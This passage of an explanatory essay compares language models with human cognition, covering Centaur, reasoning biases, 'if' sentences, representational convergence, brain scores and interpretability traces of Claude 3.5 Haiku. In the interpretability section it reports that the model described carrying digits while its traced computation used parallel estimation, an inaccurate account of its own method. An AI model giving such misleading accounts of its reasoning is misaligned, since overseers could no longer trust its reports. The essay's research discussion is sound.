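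They also note that Llama has about 7,000 times as many weights as Psych-101 has choices. Only the added weights were trained, so they are a fairer comparison, but there are still roughly 100 million of them for under 11 million choices, which leaves plenty of room for memorising. The tests on new participants and new experiments make memorising an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but they don't show what Centaur learned instead.

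Another criticism is that Centaur does only one task. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that in all 160 experiments, Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues, rather than participating itself. A novelist can write a convincing chess champion without being able to play like one, but a novelist who always got the champion's next move right would have to know a lot about chess. The paper's description of the task seems correct, but it doesn't show what procedure Centaur uses to continue the story.

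In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that a system can match Centaur's predictions without being a plausible model of the mind. They gave five general-purpose language models a document about the rewards in the two-step task and measured how well each model's choices matched people's. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, fairly close to Centaur's 0.51, although none had been trained on Psych-101.

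This comparison is weaker than it looks. Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't consistently read the models' probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking for each decision 150 times, and they used only 300 decisions. When they removed the current round's reward information from the document for two of the models, the scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as tossing a coin. Much of the fit therefore came from the information they supplied. The experiment shows that a good score on one task is little evidence of what produced it, though it doesn't show that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

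They also compared Centaur's design with four features of how people are thought to do the task: updating the value of each option after every reward, working out where each ship is likely to lead, holding information between the two choices, and having a small working memory. They credited Centaur only with holding information. They judged that it failed the first because its weights don't change during the task. But a language model can adapt to rewards recorded earlier in its input without changing its weights, so this verdict holds only if changing weights is the only kind of learning that counts. They based their verdict on working out where the ships lead on how such networks process text in general, and did not search Centaur's internal states for an estimate of this. Researchers could still test whether it has one.

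Researchers have a similar dispute over response times. People take longer to choose when they are less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 77% for the psychologists' models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this adds nothing new, because the uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to people's choices. The times are new data, so the match isn't quite automatic, but it doesn't show how long Centaur itself takes or which steps it goes through.

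*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a Centaur with human limits would give psychologists little, because they aim to explain behaviour and not only to predict it. Binz and colleagues had presented prediction as a step towards a theory, and their paper includes an example. People in an earlier experiment had chosen between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people counted the positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This explained the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule missed, and found that in all of them people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations was easy to understand and fitted the data as well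 as Centaur did.

That seems a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless for psychology, but it works equally well whether or not Centaur thinks like a person. In this example, the revised rule explains the human behaviour, and Centaur only showed where to look for it.

### Believable conclusions

Some human errors are so regular that psychologists can look for them in a machine without training it on people's choices. In one group of these errors, called content effects, the subject of an argument influences how people judge its logic. For example, the argument "all birds lay eggs, hens lay eggs, so hens are birds" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Replacing hens with trout makes the flaw obvious, because the conclusion is then false. People accept arguments like the one about hens more often than arguments like the one about trout, although both have the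 same form. They also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they find absurd.

Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models of the time showed content effects similar to people's. This is a strict likeness in behaviour, because it includes the mistakes, but it's weaker evidence that models and people reason by the same procedure. A model that predicts text may give "trout are birds" a low probability whatever the premises are, because people rarely write it. People might reject the same conclusion because they check it against what they know before they check the logic. The two biases would look alike on a test of valid and invalid arguments.

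A year later, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski studied questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. As language models grew larger, they made this kind of human-like mistake more often, until the models behind ChatGPT, which mostly answered correctly.

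### What "if" suggests

People also draw conclusions that go beyond logic but make sense in conversation. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" will assume they won't get the money if they don't mow. In logic, though, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so the speaker could pay anyway without having lied. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" works differently, because the pizza is there whether or not the listener is hungry. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional.

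Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on two kinds of "if" sentence in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the important trials, the "if" part was false. In an example of the first kind, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary said, and the expected human answer is no. In an example of the second kind, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John isn't hungry. The question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is yes.

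People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for ordinary conditionals and 57% for biscuit conditionals. The models did much worse on both, although they matched people on control questions, where the "if" part was true. Most of them applied a single rule to everything:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the strict logical meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer in 11% of the ordinary trials and 3% of the biscuit ones.
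- Eight models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, read every "if" as "only if". This gave Llama 3.3 a score of 97% on the ordinary trials but only 17% on the biscuit ones, because it tended to deny that there was any pizza.

Llama 3.3's results show how a high score can mislead. It gave the expected answer about the lawn more often than people did, but it treated the pizza sentence the same way, so it apparently hadn't worked out what the speaker meant. A test with only sentences like the one about the lawn would have made it look very human.

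In this study, "accuracy" means giving the expected conversational answer. Mary's statement doesn't logically determine whether Paul got paid, so a model that answers that it's impossible to tell has made no logical error. The question also begins "Based on what Mary says", which could encourage a literal reading. For biscuit conditionals, people gave the expected answer only slightly more than half the time, so a model that always gave it would score higher than people but behave differently from them. The human sample excluded anyone who reported being neurodivergent, which may have made people look more uniform than they are.

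Even with these reservations, people clearly moved between interpretations to suit the sentence, while most models did not. The difference was much the same in all four languages and didn't depend on whether a model was designed for step-by-step reasoning. But the tests date from October and November 2025, and models released since then may do better.

### Do human-like errors fade as models improve?

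On questions with a correct answer, shared mistakes have to fade eventually as models improve, because a model that makes no mistakes can't share any with people, and its error consistency with them is zero. The models that stopped getting the bat-and-ball problem wrong became less like people because they got better at it. GPT-5's literal reading of "if" may be a related case, since it followed the logic more strictly than people did. But that change is not simply an improvement, because a listener who can't tell that the pizza is there whether or not the "if" part is true has misunderstood the sentence.

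Many questions, such as how much blame each of two careless drivers deserves, have no correct answer for people and models to converge on. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, many with questions of this kind, and tested 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on them. Fit was measured by *R*², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave figures above 0.9 for all three.

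Larger models matched people's answers more closely. Among models with public weights, newer ones had no clear advantage on text or images once size was taken into account. The match with people improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding over the same two years. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because training can automatically reward correct proofs and working programs, but has no such check for whether a judgement of blame matches what people would say.

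The researchers considered whether the models might differ from people because the models reason better. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely in the experiments where it did better relative to them. The sample is small, but this fits a pattern in which improvement tends to make a model's answers more like people's until it overtakes them at the task. Further improvement then makes its answers less like theirs, because it avoids mistakes that people still make.

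Poor data doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model can also match people's average answer without matching the variety in their answers. The models in the study gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked a question, whereas different people disagree. To compare the range of opinion, Wu and colleagues had to ask each model to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On text experiments, the best estimates were about twice as far from the human distribution as two halves of the human sample were from each other. This comparison measures how well a model predicts people's disagreements, which is different from answering as a varied group of people would.

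## Organising the world in the same way

A system's representation of an item is the pattern of internal activity that the item produces. In a neural network, the pattern is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. A unit is a single element of the network, and a layer is a group of units that calculate at the same stage. In a brain, the pattern could be the firing rates of many neurons.

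Two such patterns are hard to compare directly, because a unit in one system has no obvious counterpart in the other. *Representational geometry* describes a solution, which is to work out how similar the items are to one another within each system and then compare those similarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that this method can compare a brain with a computer model, or one species with another.

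### Five items in two networks

Suppose network A has two units, network B has three, and both receive the same five pictures.

| Picture | Activity in A | Activity in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 9, 2 | 3, 0, 1 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Cat | 7, 4 | 0, 0, 1 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
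| Shark | 5, 7 | 6, 1, 3 | cat, submarine | submarine, wolf | 1 |
| Submarine | 1, 8 | 7, 2, 3 | shark, cat | shark, wolf | 1 |

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences. In A, the dog and the cat are √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 apart, and in B they are 1 apart. Each picture has two nearest neighbours, and the networks share eight of the ten, so their neighbour overlap is 0.8.

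This is less impressive than it sounds, because the expected overlap would be 0.5 even if B had arranged the pictures at random. Each of a picture's two neighbours in A would have a 2 in 4 chance of also being its neighbour in B.

Neighbour overlap also ignores distances. The dog is closest to the wolf in A and to the cat in B, but this doesn't lower the score. Representational similarity analysis takes distances into account by ranking all ten pairs of pictures by distance in each network and correlating the two rankings, which gives 0.66 here.

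### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks trained on any kind of data become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. They compared photographs and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things. Their hypothesis is close to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but they tested theirs on trained networks.

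Researchers compared 78 vision models, which are networks trained on images. The models that could do more visual tasks had representations that were more alike than those of the weaker models.

They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also among the ten nearest to the picture's own caption in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, so even the best pair of models shared, on average, fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

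They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it. Training also favours simple solutions over needlessly complicated ones, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

They also proved convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations *a* and *b* will approach, up to a constant,

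log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

If two things occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log 8, whether the network is trained on pictures or text. The proof requires each event to correspond to exactly one picture and exactly one description. Colours come fairly close to the ideal result. When Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred together in photographs, the arrangement roughly matched the one in language models, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

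Many other things fit the ideal less well. Huh and colleagues asked, for example, how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also noted that AI researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so some of the convergence may come from the designers rather than the world.

### Finding the true zero

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

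The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Some measures, including the common centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of items at once. When a layer has far more units than there are items in the test, random patterns of activity are all about equally unlike one another. Each item then resembles only itself in both of two unrelated networks, and this shared pattern raises their similarity score. The inflation grows with the ratio of units to items, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparisons Gröger and colleagues examined.

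The second cause is depth, the number of layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of a misleadingly high score, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be 98%. Nearby layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still increases with depth.

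Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by measuring what the same procedure finds when there is nothing to find:

1. Compare every pair of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, repeat the whole search, and keep the highest score again.
3. Do this with many different shuffles, and find the score that only about 5% of them exceed. This becomes the new zero.
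4. Rescale the original score so that a perfect match still counts as 1.

If the original score is 0.50 and the new zero is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17. Any original score below 0.40 becomes zero.

Neighbour overlap needs much less correction. With *n* items and *k* neighbours for each, its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of the number of units. If *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,001, each of an item's ten neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is 0.01. The score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found was therefore about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, although searching over layers raises that level somewhat.

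Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. So there is still evidence that more capable models agree on which items are near each other, but the correction removed most of the evidence that they agree on the overall geometry. Even among neighbours, the models didn't agree on the distances. Gröger and colleagues call the remaining, weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

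### Links without distances

This result seems to show that agreement is local, but it could instead be due to distances, which CKA depends on and neighbour overlap ignores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the effects of distance and scale.

To compare the whole arrangement without comparing distances, they connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links the trees shared. In the example of the five pictures, both trees link dog with wolf, dog with cat, and shark with submarine. Model A connects the two groups through cat and shark, while model B connects them through wolf and shark, so the trees share three of their four links.

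All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally increased with the models' size. You et al. conclude that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tree always includes the link between an item and its single nearest neighbour. The two measures therefore partly count the same thing, which helps explain the 0.968 correlation between their scores.

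You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit the more its distance differed between the two models. Under a mild penalty, a 10% difference in distance removed 9% of the credit, and the models kept about 85% of their original score. Under a stricter penalty, the same difference removed 61%, and they kept between 35% and 39%. A stricter penalty will lower any imperfect score, so the drop proves little. But the tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded, both for neighbours and for trees. Differences in distance therefore seem to matter more than whether the measure is local or global.

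### Coarse and fine agreement

Using only about a thousand pictures also makes agreement easier. If the set contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will both group them together. With a million pictures, the vision model may match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set from 1,024 items to 15 million. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, which suggests that the two models agree on broad categories but not on the finer arrangement within them.

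Another paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), attributes at least part of the fall to scale, because the tenth neighbour is much closer in a larger set, which makes the test stricter. This can't explain the whole difference, though, because when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions didn't remove the difference either, since they stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

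Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer came closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose. This may depend on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the comparison with detailed captions written by people, and found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's score on a general-knowledge exam and its overlap with a vision model. Shortening the captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. Scores on school mathematics problems had no significant correlation with overlap, which makes sense if the overlap mostly reflects knowledge of what the world contains.

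With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data. This supports the convergence argument's prediction that systems become more alike as they get better at modelling the same things, but only for their coarse categories.

### What a state is about

Similar arrangements don't show that two systems represent the same things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and the person made a mistake. But if the state means whatever correlates with it, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person was right. A theory of what states represent must allow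 for such mistakes, so it can't rely on correlation alone.

One answer is that a state's meaning depends on its function. For example, a state means "dog" because it evolved to help animals respond to dogs. This seems to exclude AI systems, which did not evolve. But the philosopher Nicholas Shea says functions can also come from learning, if a state reliably contributes to a system's successes. Landau and Keren therefore think researchers should find out which parts of a network use a state, and how it contributes to success and failure on particular tasks.

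Their objection is strong against the claim that networks are converging on the structure of reality, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that two networks group the same items together. It does give a reason to test unusual items, since two states can respond to the same things in one set of pictures and to different things in another.

### Choosing the odd one out

Two networks could closely resemble each other and still differ from people. Researchers often use the odd-one-out task to compare networks with people. A person sees three pictures, perhaps a lizard, a dog and a fern, and chooses the one that least belongs. For a network, researchers calculate which two pictures have the most similar representations and count the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

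*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reported that making image classifiers larger improved their accuracy but did not consistently make their similarity judgements more like people's.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) looked for where vision models and people differ. They tested the models on three kinds of choice, trained them to be more like people, and tested them again. The table shows how often the models made the same choice as most people.

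| Kind of choice | Before training | After training | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were already good at picking out which of three pictures came from a different category than the other two. They were much worse at judging which two were more closely related when all three came from different broad categories. For example, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

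To train the models, the researchers first adjusted one vision model to match 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They used it to produce human-like answers for ten million new sets of three pictures, and trained the other models on those answers. After this training, the models placed the lizards closer to other animals. They also matched the majority's choice between broad categories more often than people agreed with one another, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority.

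The trained models were also less certain about the choices that took people longer. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. When the models had to learn new categories from one example each, the extra training improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. So human-like organisation was useful, but the models' original training had not produced it.

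Training on text as well as images did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google trained on both, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models trained on human choices. Similarly, *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that GPT models' similarity ratings of images were further from people's when the two items came from different categories than when they came from the same one.

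People and AI systems can also choose the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each, they identified about 70 properties that would explain the choices, such as being round or related to food. Most of the human properties concerned what an object is, while more of the network's concerned how it looks. Four other networks had a similar visual bias.

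The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, and some properties seemed to match well. But one property that looked like "animal" in both was strong in the network for some pictures of cages and mesh, and weak for some animals. A test with only typical animals would have missed this difference, which is the kind of ambiguity that Fodor's problem concerns. In a sizeable share of cases, the network chose the same picture as people but used quite different properties to do so.

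### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare language models with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Most used an encoding model. A person listens to a story in the scanner, and a language model processes the same words. For each point in the brain, a statistical procedure finds the weighted sum of the model's unit activities that best predicts the response there. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score.

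Several studies in the review found that larger models have higher brain scores. In one, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised the score by about the same amount. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to hear, gave nearly the same score as training on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis.

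That seems too generous, because the review also covers a study that challenges the benefit of size. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and number of units. After they accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A larger model gives the statistical procedure more units to choose from, and some will be useful even if the model has learned nothing.

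Another reason a system quite unlike a brain can predict brain activity is that both respond to the same story. A railway timetable predicts how loud a station will be at each hour because both depend on the trains, even though a timetable works nothing like a crowd. Similarly, if part of the brain responds more to long words, any system that registers word length will help predict activity there.

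Researchers can reduce this problem by first removing everything that simple features predict. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva did this for information about individual words and for how well a model predicts the next word. The model still predicted some of the activity in the brain's language regions, so those features didn't fully explain its success.

Another reason is that the procedure can leave out most of the model. Suppose a layer has 4,000 units, and ten of them carry the information that some part of the brain responds to. The procedure can give those ten large weights and the other 3,990 almost none. The brain score may then be high even though nearly everything in the layer has no counterpart in that part of the brain. Representational similarity analysis is stricter here, because in its usual form it doesn't fit weights to the units, so the other 3,990 would affect the result.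 Only a few of the 25 studies used it.

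## Carrying out the same steps

Researchers have two main ways to test whether two systems reach an answer by the same sequence of steps. They can trace the activity inside a network and then alter it, to see whether the output changes as the trace predicts. They can also compare how much effort different problems take. Researchers can seldom trace and alter a person's thinking this way, so most of what they know about the human steps comes from errors, timing and brain recordings.

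### Tracing steps inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at some of its answers. A single unit in a neural network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features". Each feature is inactive most of the time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers could then calculate which features activated which others, and which ones led to the answer.

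The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as a single fact, but the trace suggested that it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Since a trace describes the imitation, the researchers tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although the model also has a shortcut that skips it.

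The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain why the network moves information between words as it does. The results can show that a model sometimes uses a procedure, but not how often.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add numbers such as 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

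Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the problem into two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which activates one for a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for that combination, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

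The two paths then combine. Among the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, since 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

This is partly like what people do, since many people have also memorised the sums of single digits. But the model doesn't carry, so the two methods should produce different mistakes. A person who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85, and so would the model if its estimate were too low. However, forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, and it can't happen with 31 + 24, where there is nothing to carry. A poor estimate could turn that sum into either 45 or 65. People also have other ways of adding in their heads, such as adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, so the model's method differs more clearly from the schoolbook method than from human mental arithmetic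 as a whole.

The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had apparently learned an addition step it could reuse, not just the answers to particular sums.

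### The model's account of its own method

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same two paths, so the explanation was wrong.

The model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its actual calculation, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which mostly describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made correct answers more likely. Neither kind of learning required the two to match.

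A human-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence of a human-like procedure, though some of what a model writes about its reasoning may still be accurate. In this case the model gave its answer in one word and explained it afterwards, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. But if a model writes "carry the 1" before it answers, the later tokens can depend on those words, so the written steps may be part of the calculation. Researchers can test this by changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

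### Adding by rotation

An earlier result showed how unfamiliar a network's arithmetic can be. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network used 113 numbers instead of 12 and learned only from sums and their answers.

It represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combined them in the way this identity describes:

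cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

On the 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network did this with several sets of angles at once and gave the answer that fitted them best.

Whether this is human-like depends on how finely one divides the steps. A person using a clock face might naturally turn a pointer by 9 hours and then by 5, but hardly anyone would calculate the result by multiplying sines and cosines.

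### Choosing the rhyme first

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for writing rhymes looks more like a person's. Because a language model produces one token at a time, it could write most of a line without a plan and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. It could also choose the last word before starting the line and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line compared the person's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a line that led to "habit" instead. Suppressing them at later tokens had no effect.

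The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In one poem, activating "green" changed the second line from a description of a peaceful night to a description of a meadow.

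Many poets would recognise the strategy of choosing a rhyme and writing towards it. The interventions are much better evidence that the model does this than a good rhyme would be, because when the researchers changed the plan, the line changed to match. However, they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also didn't study human poets, so the likeness is in the general strategy and may not extend to how people and the model find rhymes.

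### Comparing effort

Effort is easier to compare than internal activity because researchers can measure it in both people and models. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. They gave the same problems, of seven types, to people and to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They measured people's effort by time and the models' effort by the number of tokens in their written reasoning, since a model's running time depends largely on hardware.

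The models wrote more on problems that took people longer. This was also true across types of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about working out how one coloured grid becomes another took the most.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 for what appear to be the same seven tasks. One measure therefore accounts for 12% to 79% of the variation in the other, depending on the task.

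Part of such a correlation could come from longer questions, which take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrected for this in a study of abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After the researchers controlled for it, the length of models' reasoning still correlated with those times.

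These results show that people and models find many of the same problems hard, but so can systems that use quite different procedures. The effort of the adding device and the column device would also be strongly correlated on a mixture of easy and hard multiplications. A better test of people and models would use pairs of problems where the change in effort depends on which procedure is used, as it does between 17 × 11 and 17 × 99 for the two devices.

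Written tokens are also an imperfect measure of a model's steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any reasoning. De Varda notes that reasoning models often write errors or nonsense on the way to a correct answer, and suggests that the real calculation is probably non-verbal.

A mismatch can be more informative than a match, because two systems that use the same procedure under the same conditions should respond to changes in the same way. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a mismatch in judgements of how natural a sentence sounds. When people read some other text first, they rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower. Seeing a picture first has hardly any such effect on people, but it does affect models. One explanation is that people filter out the picture while judging the sentence, whereas a model keeps it as part of its input.

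Lappin also discusses sentences in which several nouns come between a subject and its verb. People lose track of which noun the verb should agree with, but language models often do better because they can refer back to every word. Lappin concludes that models and people process language in strikingly different ways. The agreement result is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the picture result, because two systems could follow the same grammatical procedure with different amounts of memory.

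### Structures that resemble symbols

Many cognitive scientists have described human reasoning as operations on symbols, which are separate items that can be combined in structured ways. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three symbols in different positions. A neural network works only with lists of numbers, and if it simply added the lists for the three words, both sentences would give the same total.

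In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, which is to multiply each item by its position before adding. Suppose A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Then CA is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

and AC is (1, 3). To turn CA into CB, one subtracts 1 × (0, 1) and adds 2 × (0, 1), which gives (3, 2).

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn to encode information this way without being designed to. The structure would be hard to see directly because a network can stretch and rotate the whole arrangement. So the researchers fitted a formula like Smolensky's to a network's internal states, replaced those states with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave correct answers.

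The researchers did this most thoroughly with GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. Its average accuracy with the substituted states was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. They could also edit part of a structure. In the structure for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" so that it described the economists, and the model usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended about 90% of the time.

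To test whether the formula had just memorised a separate code for each combination of item and position, the researchers left some combinations out when fitting it. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the formula still handled the missing combinations much better than it could have if their codes were unrelated.

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares this kind of structure to a pointillist painting, whose pattern appears only when the viewer steps back from the dots. McCoy and colleagues think networks only approximate symbol systems, which would explain why the edits usually worked but sometimes failed.

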